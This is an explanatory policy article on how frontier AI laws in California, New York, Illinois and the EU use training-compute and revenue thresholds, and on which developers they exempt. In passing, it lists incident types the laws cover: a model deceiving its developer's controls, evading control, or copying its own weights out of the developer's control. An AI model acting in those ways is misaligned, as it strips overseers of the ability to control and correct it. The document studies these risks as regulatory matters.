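# Size and compute thresholds that exempt small developers from frontier AI laws

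## What do frontier AI laws regulate, and how do they measure size?

Frontier AI laws impose duties on companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The main examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for models that it presumes to pose "systemic risk". Legislators had rare but very large harms in mind, such as help with building a biological weapon, and intended the heaviest duties for a handful of developers. The laws identify these developers by the amount of computation used to train their models, and the state laws also use the developer's revenue. Developers below these thresholds have few or no duties under the laws.

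All four laws apply to what computer scientists call foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, on a broad body of text, images or other data, and people then adapt it to many uses. SB 53, in Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A spam filter does not qualify, however large it is. The EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which means nearly the same thing as foundation model.

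The meaning of "frontier model" varies, and a model can be at the frontier in the ordinary sense but far below the legal threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the most capable foundation models of the day, and its examples from March 2025 include two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The three state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Neither Chinese model appears on a mid-2025 list of models above a tenth of that figure, compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

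### What the laws require

The state laws mostly impose legally binding paperwork requirements. SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and notify the authorities of serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work). The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks but excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours under the RAISE Act and dependent on severity under SB 53.

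These rules don't set a level of safety that a model must meet. Analysts for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 in 2025 as a "light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for safety plans but requires developers to explain what they do. The EU's AI Act requires more. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a provider above the Act's threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

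Under these laws, a company above the threshold may build whatever it likes, provided that it meets the duties that come with that size. The laws don't require a licence, which would mean getting official approval before training or releasing a model, and they set no cap on how large a training run can be.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The figure 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, which is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23.

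This total differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In an example from Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 20,000 chips running at full speed for half a year.

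A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records and estimate it before training begins. Most companies do not publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the length of the training run where it knows both, or works from the size of the model and its training data. Otherwise, it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When its researchers tried this last method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that it put at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that level.

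Laws and researchers also differ on which computing to count. After the main run ("pre-training"), developers train a model further to make it follow instructions or reason better. The EU Act's preamble counts this later training toward the total, along with the computing used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would leave the later training out. In 2024 they put fine-tuning at around 1% of the main run, too little to justify measuring again after every adjustment. That argument is weaker now because developers rely much more on later training.

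### What 10^26 FLOP costs

The formula for turning FLOP into dollars comes from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume an Nvidia H800 chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and a utilisation (the share of peak speed a real training run achieves) of 15–35% for the main run. At the midpoints of 25% and $2.25, one chip performs 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million. The cost ranges from $120 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour to $560 million at 15% and $3.00.

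Current prices point to the lower half of that range. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) put the median rental price at $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for the generation of chips that includes the H100, a close relative of the H800. At that price the same run costs $180 million. (The newest chips rent for $5.45 but do more work per hour, so their price can't be used directly in this calculation.) As a rough check, Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". Epoch AI's own estimate for that model, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, comes to $43 million with the favourable assumptions and $91 million at the midpoints. Either Anthropic's training is cheaper than these assumptions imply, or the estimate is a little high.

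| Training compute | Approximate cost (range) | Models of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $250,000 ($120,000–560,000) | Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, reported at somewhat less |
| 10^25 FLOP | $25 million ($12–56 million) | Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25), GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 FLOP | $250 million ($120–560 million) | Claude Opus 4 (perhaps 1.5 × 10^26), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) |

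A startup with modest funding can pay for a training run of 10^23 FLOP, but hardly any university could pay for one of 10^26. The final run is a small part of what a leading company spends on developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of the models it released and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs took up 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. A company that can learn from the leaders which ideas work may avoid some of the other spending, although Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show this.

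The number of developers above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection reflects growth in the compute used to train leading language models, which Epoch AI estimates has increased about fivefold a year since 2020.

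### Where the 10^26 line came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Companies developing a model above that threshold had to report it to the federal government, describe how they protected its weights, and share the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make it misbehave. For foreign customers training large models on American cloud services, the order (Federal Register, 2023) used 10^26 only as a temporary threshold until the Secretary of Commerce had worked out better technical conditions. That provision also set a minimum computing cluster size of 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed reaches 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

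No model had reached the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order, so it made sense as a way to cover the next generation of models while leaving existing ones alone. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary, which is fair as a criticism of the exact number, since nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 rather than at a third of it or three times as much. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

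By then California had adopted the same number in SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that this was about ten times the compute of any model then in existence. One estimate put the cost of a run that size at $250 million, so the cost test probably would have made no difference at first. As computing got cheaper, though, it would have exempted developers of modest means once a run of 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million. Under the June 2024 version of the bill, a new state body could have revised the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million.

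SB 1047 required much more than publication. Developers had to be able to shut a model down completely before they began training it. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and outside audits were to begin in 2028. Still, the committee insisted that the bill did not create a licensing regime or ban models above a given size.

The California legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his reasons was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The committee's analysts had also thought it conceivable that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would one day be capable of catastrophic harm, and equally that models trained with 10^26 FLOP would prove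 harmless. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, which led to the California Report of June 2025.

### Why the California Report would not rely on compute alone

Bommasani and colleagues start with thresholds already used in American law. Businesses with revenue under $500,000 are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties, and banks with at least $250 billion in assets get closer supervision than smaller ones. For AI, they consider four possible bases for a threshold: the developer's size (its staff or revenue), the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities, and its effect on the world once in use.

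Test results and real-world effects come closest to what legislators care about, but nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before release. A company that learns only after release that the law covers it can hardly change how it trained the model. Training compute can be estimated earlier because developers budget for it in advance. There are also fairly settled methods for measuring it, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may still be the most attractive measure of cost, because data set size and money spent are harder to compare between companies.

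Their objections to using training compute alone are mostly about what happens after training. Training compute doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. Different kinds of model, such as image generators and language models, need very different amounts. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute required for a given ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Developers have also begun to use more compute when a model answers a question, which a count of training operations misses, and to train new models on the output of older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

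Heim and Koessler view compute more favorably, calling it the most suitable measure available, but they give it much the same role. Both papers recommend it as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, after which regulators would use better evidence to decide what a developer must do. Both also recommend that the threshold be adjustable, though it isn't obvious whether it should go up or down. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, but falling prices are a reason to raise it, since they allow poorer developers to reach it.

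California took some of this advice. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test for its heavier duties. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic measures of the developer, pointing out that DeepSeek is a small company with a very influential model. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's definitions by regulation, so changing a threshold now requires a new law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this and several other changes to opponents' concerns.

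All of these laws deliberately exempt some developers for being small, poor or some way behind the leaders. If a government with such a law promises other governments that nobody under its authority will build a dangerous AI system, a rival state may reasonably question that promise, because the law doesn't cover the exempt developers.

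## Which developers do California, New York and Illinois leave out?

The three state laws apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Of these, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must meet every duty in the law. Those with less must meet only a few, and the laws provide no fine if they don't. California wrote this scheme first, and New York and Illinois copied much of it word for word.

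### What SB 53 requires at each size

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in the Emerging Technology Observatory's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed 10^26 operations. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it plans to take past that threshold.

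The revenue test applies to the company "together with its affiliates", meaning any firm that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controlling owner. A laboratory inside a large technology group therefore has to count the whole group's sales, including those unrelated to AI. A minority investor's sales don't count unless its stake gives it control of the laboratory, and money from investors isn't revenue. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, even if it trained its model long before.

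Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one;
- report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
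- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models and about how it manages that risk, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith;
- let the employees who work on such risks report dangers without retaliation, and notify them of that right.

A developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue has to include only seven items in its transparency report, none of which concerns danger: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Many developers already publish a "model card" or "system card" describing each new model, and the law lets them include the seven items there.

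The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that uses deception against its developer's controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, whereas the July 2025 version of the bill covered any theft of weights. The same definition applies to the largest companies, so this weakness doesn't come from the thresholds.

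Large frontier developers must do all of this and more. They must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including how they decide that a model has become dangerous, how they use outside evaluators, how they secure unreleased weights, and how they handle risks from using a model internally. They must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Their transparency reports must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing.

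The two tiers differ most in how they treat internal use. A transparency report is required only when a developer deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for a purpose other than development or evaluation. A partly covered developer that keeps a model in-house therefore has no regular reports to file, and California may never learn that the model exists unless something goes wrong or an employee speaks up.

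### Who can be fined

SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers could also commit three of the punishable acts: failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and making a false statement about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers these acts only when "a large frontier developer" commits them. All frontier developers remain subject to baseline requirements, as analysts for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025, but the statute gives the Attorney General no penalty to seek against the smaller ones.

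Employees are in a stronger position than the state here, because the whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. A judge may order the developer to stop retaliating and award the employee's legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

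These rights belong only to employees whose job is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a startup may have few or none. The September amendments also removed contractors from coverage. SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so a small developer that lies to its investors or customers could still face a fraud case, as any company could.

### How California's line moved

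In early July 2025, SB 53 had only a compute threshold. The version then before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations as a "large developer", subject to all the bill's developer requirements. It included a finding that this figure "captures only highly resourced developers", which would make a revenue threshold unnecessary. The committee's analysts still proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups, using the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, agreed, and the enacted law doesn't contain the finding.

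In September, amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, which reduced the duties of some companies. The same amendments added duties for others by creating the tier of partly covered developers. Under the July proposal, a developer below the revenue threshold would have had no duties, however large its training run. For example, a company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must meet the short list of duties in the final law whether its revenue is $300 million or $50 million, while the July proposal would have applied every duty to it at $300 million and none at $50 million.

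The September amendments also exempted some models that belong to the largest companies. The July version of the bill would have applied a large developer's safety protocol to its foundation models generally and required the developer to explain any it left out. The enacted law requires a framework only for frontier models. A company with billions in revenue does not have to produce a framework, risk summary or incident report for a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations, though the law encourages it to report incidents voluntarily. The whistleblower rules, however, apply to foundation models of any size, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models and keep the law's protection.

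The legislature also dropped a provision affecting small developers. The July bill would have let the Attorney General adjust definitions, but not to cover developers with fewer resources or those well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General decided that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a prompt report to the legislature with a proposal for managing it. The legislature removed both the power to adjust definitions and this duty to report.

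The idea now appears only in the law's findings, the statements of purpose at the top of a statute. One gives the aim of tracking the most advanced AI systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In another, the legislature acknowledges that future models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk", and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". So the legislature left these developers out on purpose and expected that it might have to legislate for them later. But findings create no duties, and no official has the specific job of saying when more legislation is needed.

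### The yearly review

The closest substitute is a review by the California Department of Technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must advise the legislature on any changes needed to the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, but it can't make those changes itself.

SB 53 lists five things for the department to weigh:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a preference for matching any federal definition that fits the law's purposes;
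- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply to it, ideally before training begins;
- how simple that question is to answer;
- whether outsiders can check the answer.

No single test does best on all these criteria. A revenue test is simple and can be applied early, because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run. But outsiders often can't see a private company's accounts, and they can only estimate its training compute.

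The law also states the purpose of the definitions. "Frontier developer" should apply to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are "well-resourced". A company can have ample resources and no sales, so a test based on money raised or spent would fit the second phrase at least as well as one based on revenue. The committee's analysts also expected that the department might recommend criteria based on what models can do. The reference to the frontier is more restrictive, because a department that followed it closely would have little reason to recommend covering a small developer well behind the leaders, even one that had become dangerous, which is the case described in the legislature's finding.

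The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports still listed no filing for the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### New York and Illinois

New York ended up with the same definitions, but the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 had no revenue test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the act applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also had a clause on distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained on a larger model's output. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it substantially, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts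 RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.

The amendments, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), became law in March 2026. They repeal the original article and replace it with a close copy of SB 53. They drop the $100 million cost test, which, like the same test in SB 1047, would have excluded hardly anyone at first. They also drop the clause on distilled models. A developer that distils a frontier model using 10^24 operations of its own now has no duties under any of the three states' laws, because the laws count the compute used to modify an existing model, and distillation produces a new one.

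New York replaced its cost test with California's revenue test for the heavier duties, which makes a large difference to a company that spends a lot before it sells anything. The maximum penalty also fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only large frontier developers face it. California's committee analysts had put the original maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

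The New York legislature copied many of California's findings but left out both findings about smaller companies. It gave its regulator more power than California did, though. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, and this power isn't limited to large developers, so it could probably demand more from partly covered developers. But the act doesn't authorise the office to change the definitions, so it seems unable to impose requirements on uncovered developers.

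Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires a yearly independent audit, but only for large frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider this audit a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Audits begin in 2028, and a developer that becomes large later has 90 days before the requirement applies.

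The table shows who owes what in each state. "All" means every frontier developer, and "large" means only those above $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report on release | All | All | All |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | All | All | All |
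| Protection for employees who report dangers | All | Not in the act | All |
| Published frontier AI framework | Large | Large | Large, from 2028 |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | Large | Large | Large |
| Summaries to the state on risk from internal use | Large | Large | Large |
| Disclosure statement naming owners, and a share of the state's costs | None | Large | Large, from 2027 |
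| Independent audit | None | None | Large, yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large, $1 million per violation | Large, $1 million, then $3 million | Large, $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois protects whistleblowers at every frontier developer, but its act includes neither a penalty for retaliation nor a right to sue, so an employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York and Illinois also impose a separate fine of $1,000 a day on "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. Neither act defines "large frontier model." Only large frontier developers have to file, so the legislators presumably meant to fine only them, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

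### A company with $2 billion and no revenue

Suppose a new AI company has raised $2 billion from investors, has nothing to sell yet, and is training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At the midpoint of Denain and Wu's cost assumptions, the run costs about $500 million, a quarter of the company's money. Because the company has no revenue, it is partly covered in all three states.

In California, a small developer that trains a model above the compute threshold becomes a frontier developer when the training run starts. From then on, it must report critical safety incidents, notify its risk staff of their rights, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If it releases the model, it must also publish the seven-item report. If it uses the model only in-house, for instance to speed up its own research, it doesn't have to publish anything. It doesn't need a framework,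 and the Attorney General can't fine it under SB 53 for any violation.

New York and Illinois add little to California's requirements. The company has 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, and again faces no fine if it doesn't report. New York's original act, which based its threshold on computing costs, would have covered the company because it is spending far more than $100 million on the run. New York's switch away from that threshold did more to reduce this kind of developer's obligations than any other change to the three laws.

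If a frontier developer's sales pass $500 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in all three states on 1 January 2028, and Illinois requires it to hire an auditor after 90 days. A takeover by a large company should have the same effect sooner, because the buyer would be an affiliate and its revenue would count toward the threshold.

### A university laboratory at 10^24 operations

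None of the three states' laws cover a university laboratory that trains a model with 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the threshold. The laws count each model's operations separately, so the laboratory would remain uncovered however many models of that size it trained.

Only New York exempts universities, and the exemption survived the rewrite of the RAISE Act. The act doesn't apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York State "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also doesn't apply to Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that runs a shared computing centre. The exemption would start to matter if a shared public computer let a university do training runs of 10^26 operations. It probably wouldn't cover a university's commercial product, or research at a university in another state that released its model in New York.

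California's SB 53, which the University of California supported, has no exemption for universities. The law also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give academics more capacity, though that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it. A Californian university that trained a frontier model on the cluster would not be exempt.

Illinois's definition of a "person" may create an exemption that the law doesn't state explicitly. The definition lists individuals, companies, associations and other "nongovernmental" organisations, so it would cover a private university such as Northwestern but arguably not a state university, since that is part of the government. New York's act has the same definition, so federal laboratories also seem to fall outside both laws, whatever models they train. California's SB 53 doesn't define "person" for these purposes.

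If a private Illinois university did train a model using more than 10^26 operations, its gross revenue would presumably include tuition, grants and income from any hospitals it runs. A large university could easily exceed $500 million and would then need a framework and a yearly audit. A company that used as much compute but had no sales would need neither, even with $2 billion in the bank.

### A retailer that fine-tunes an open-weight model

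None of the three laws exempts open-weight models. Each defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes releasing weights. A frontier developer that posts its weights online must publish the same transparency report as one that sells access to a closed model. Illinois excludes releases made mainly for research, while California and New York exclude only those made mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer might argue that it published weights mainly for researchers, but that argument looks weak if anyone can download them.

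It is less clear whether a company becomes a frontier developer by modifying someone else's model. Suppose a supermarket chain downloads an open-weight model whose original developer used 3 × 10^26 operations. The chain fine-tunes the model on its customer service records with another 10^21 operations, a tiny fraction of the original compute, and puts the result on its website as a shopping assistant. Whether the chain is now a frontier developer depends on whether the original developer's compute counts toward the chain's total.

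All three laws count toward a model's total the computing for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". They don't require the same company to have done both. On that basis, the shopping assistant took just over 3 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. If fine-tuning it means the chain "trained" it, the chain looks like a frontier developer, and with sales far above $500 million, it would be a large one.

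The definition of a frontier developer in California and New York suggests the opposite. It applies to a person who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification. The supermarket chain used 10^21 operations, which is 100,000 times too few. The simplest way to reconcile the two clauses is to use the total computing power to determine whether the model is a frontier model, and the person's own computing power to determine whether that person is a frontier developer. The shopping assistant would then be a frontier model, but the chain would have no obligations for it under these laws.

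That seems the better reading, partly because the alternative has odd results. A supermarket chain would have to write a frontier AI framework and face fines of $1 million, while the company training its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations and no revenue would be exempt from both. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that tests based on a developer's size could cover "massive, established companies in other industries" that were only trying out AI.

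The wording in Illinois gives the chain less protection. Its legislature shortened the definition to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", dropping the words about what the person has used. I suspect most courts would still read this as referring to the trainer's own computing power, but the Californian text is clearer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies that develop foundation models and do business in New York to begin by assessing whether they qualify as frontier developers. For a company that modifies someone else's model, that means deciding whose computing power counts.

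Counting only a person's own computing spares the supermarket, but it opens a gap higher up. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Suppose that an AI company downloads it and trains it further with 7 × 10^25 operations of its own:

3.8 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 = 1.08 × 10^26

The finished model is over the threshold, but neither Meta nor the second company has used 10^26 operations on it. Under the reading that protects the supermarket, this is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so no one has to report anything about it. The second company would have spent well over $100 million, so hobbyists couldn't use this loophole. It becomes more important as developers put a growing share of their computing into later training. Two companies that planned such a split together would have a harder time in New York and Illinois, where a "person" can be a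 group "acting in concert".

Industry groups worried that the original developer would have to answer for what others did to its model. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for a clause in SB 53 stating that a frontier developer's duties don't extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted law has no such clause. New York's law offers limited protection by letting a large frontier developer argue that someone else is responsible for the harm from an incident. That might help the developer in a lawsuit, but it doesn't settle who has to report the incident.

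So if the shopping assistant were involved in a critical safety incident, the supermarket would probably have no duty to report it. The original developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but it is debatable whether a copy that another company has downloaded, altered and put on its own servers still counts as one. The supermarket could report the incident voluntarily, because all three states let members of the public file reports.

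## Which developers does the EU's systemic-risk tier leave out, and what does open source change?

The EU's AI Act leaves out fewer small developers than the state laws do. It has no revenue test, so a company with no revenue can face the full set of duties. Its systemic-risk tier starts above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The tier leaves out developers whose models are at or below that line, unless the European Commission decides to add a model. Releasing a model as open source changes little, because the Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork only if they are outside the tier.

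### The 10^23 line for general-purpose models

The Act's basic duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies outside the EU. The Act defines such a model by its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written prompts into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

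The figure reflects a remark in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters (weights) and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. For the common kind of language model, the guidelines give a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Training a model more than twice that size, with 3.8 billion parameters, on only 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below it.

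The 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can do many different things well.

The Commission raised this threshold after a public consultation because several of its smaller reference models came from university groups and research non-profits, and it thought those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. The Act also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, and it defines "placing on the market" as supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A university laboratory with a model of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have no obligations while it kept the model for its own research, but the basic duties would apply if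 it offered the model commercially. It is harder to say whether a free download from a university website would count as commercial activity.

The basic duties, in the official text of the European Commission's *Article 53*, are to:

- keep technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
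- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires a developer to look for catastrophic risks or reduce them.

### How a model enters the stricter tier

Those requirements begin with the systemic-risk tier, which under the European Commission's *Article 51* covers models with "high impact capabilities", defined as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

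Developers in the tier must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, interprets "serious incident" more broadly than California does. It counts the theft of a model's weights, or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control, even if no one is hurt.

The Commission wants developers to count nearly all the computing that adds to a model's abilities. If they generate 100 samples of artificial training data and keep the best ten, they must count the computing used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly available. They can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose output they use for distillation. A developer that has a trillion-parameter model write a trillion tokens of private training text would have to count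 roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP (about two operations per parameter for each token), but not the far larger amount used to train the parent. So the EU count, like the American one, can leave out most of the computing behind a distilled model.

The guidelines also accept a 30% error in the developer's estimate. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

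### Notification and the right to rebut

The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before a large run begins. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice gives the estimate and explains how the developer calculated it. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its total, because later training of the same model also counts.

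With the notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the stricter duties apply while the European Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, since it regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. A stronger argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, which the developer can support with actual or forecast benchmark results. If the Commission agrees, the stricter duties end, though the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

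Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model however badly it performs.

The Commission decides whether a model is "high-impact" by comparing it with the best models at the time of the notice, so rebuttal gets easier as the leading models pull ahead. OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the most capable models in 2023 and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A startup that trained a model with that much compute now would be competing with models that took ten times as much, and better training methods might not close the gap. Its rebuttal would have a reasonable chance of success, even if its model could do everything GPT-4 could.

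### Designating a model below the line

For models at or below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission relies on its power to designate them as posing systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. In either case, it must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

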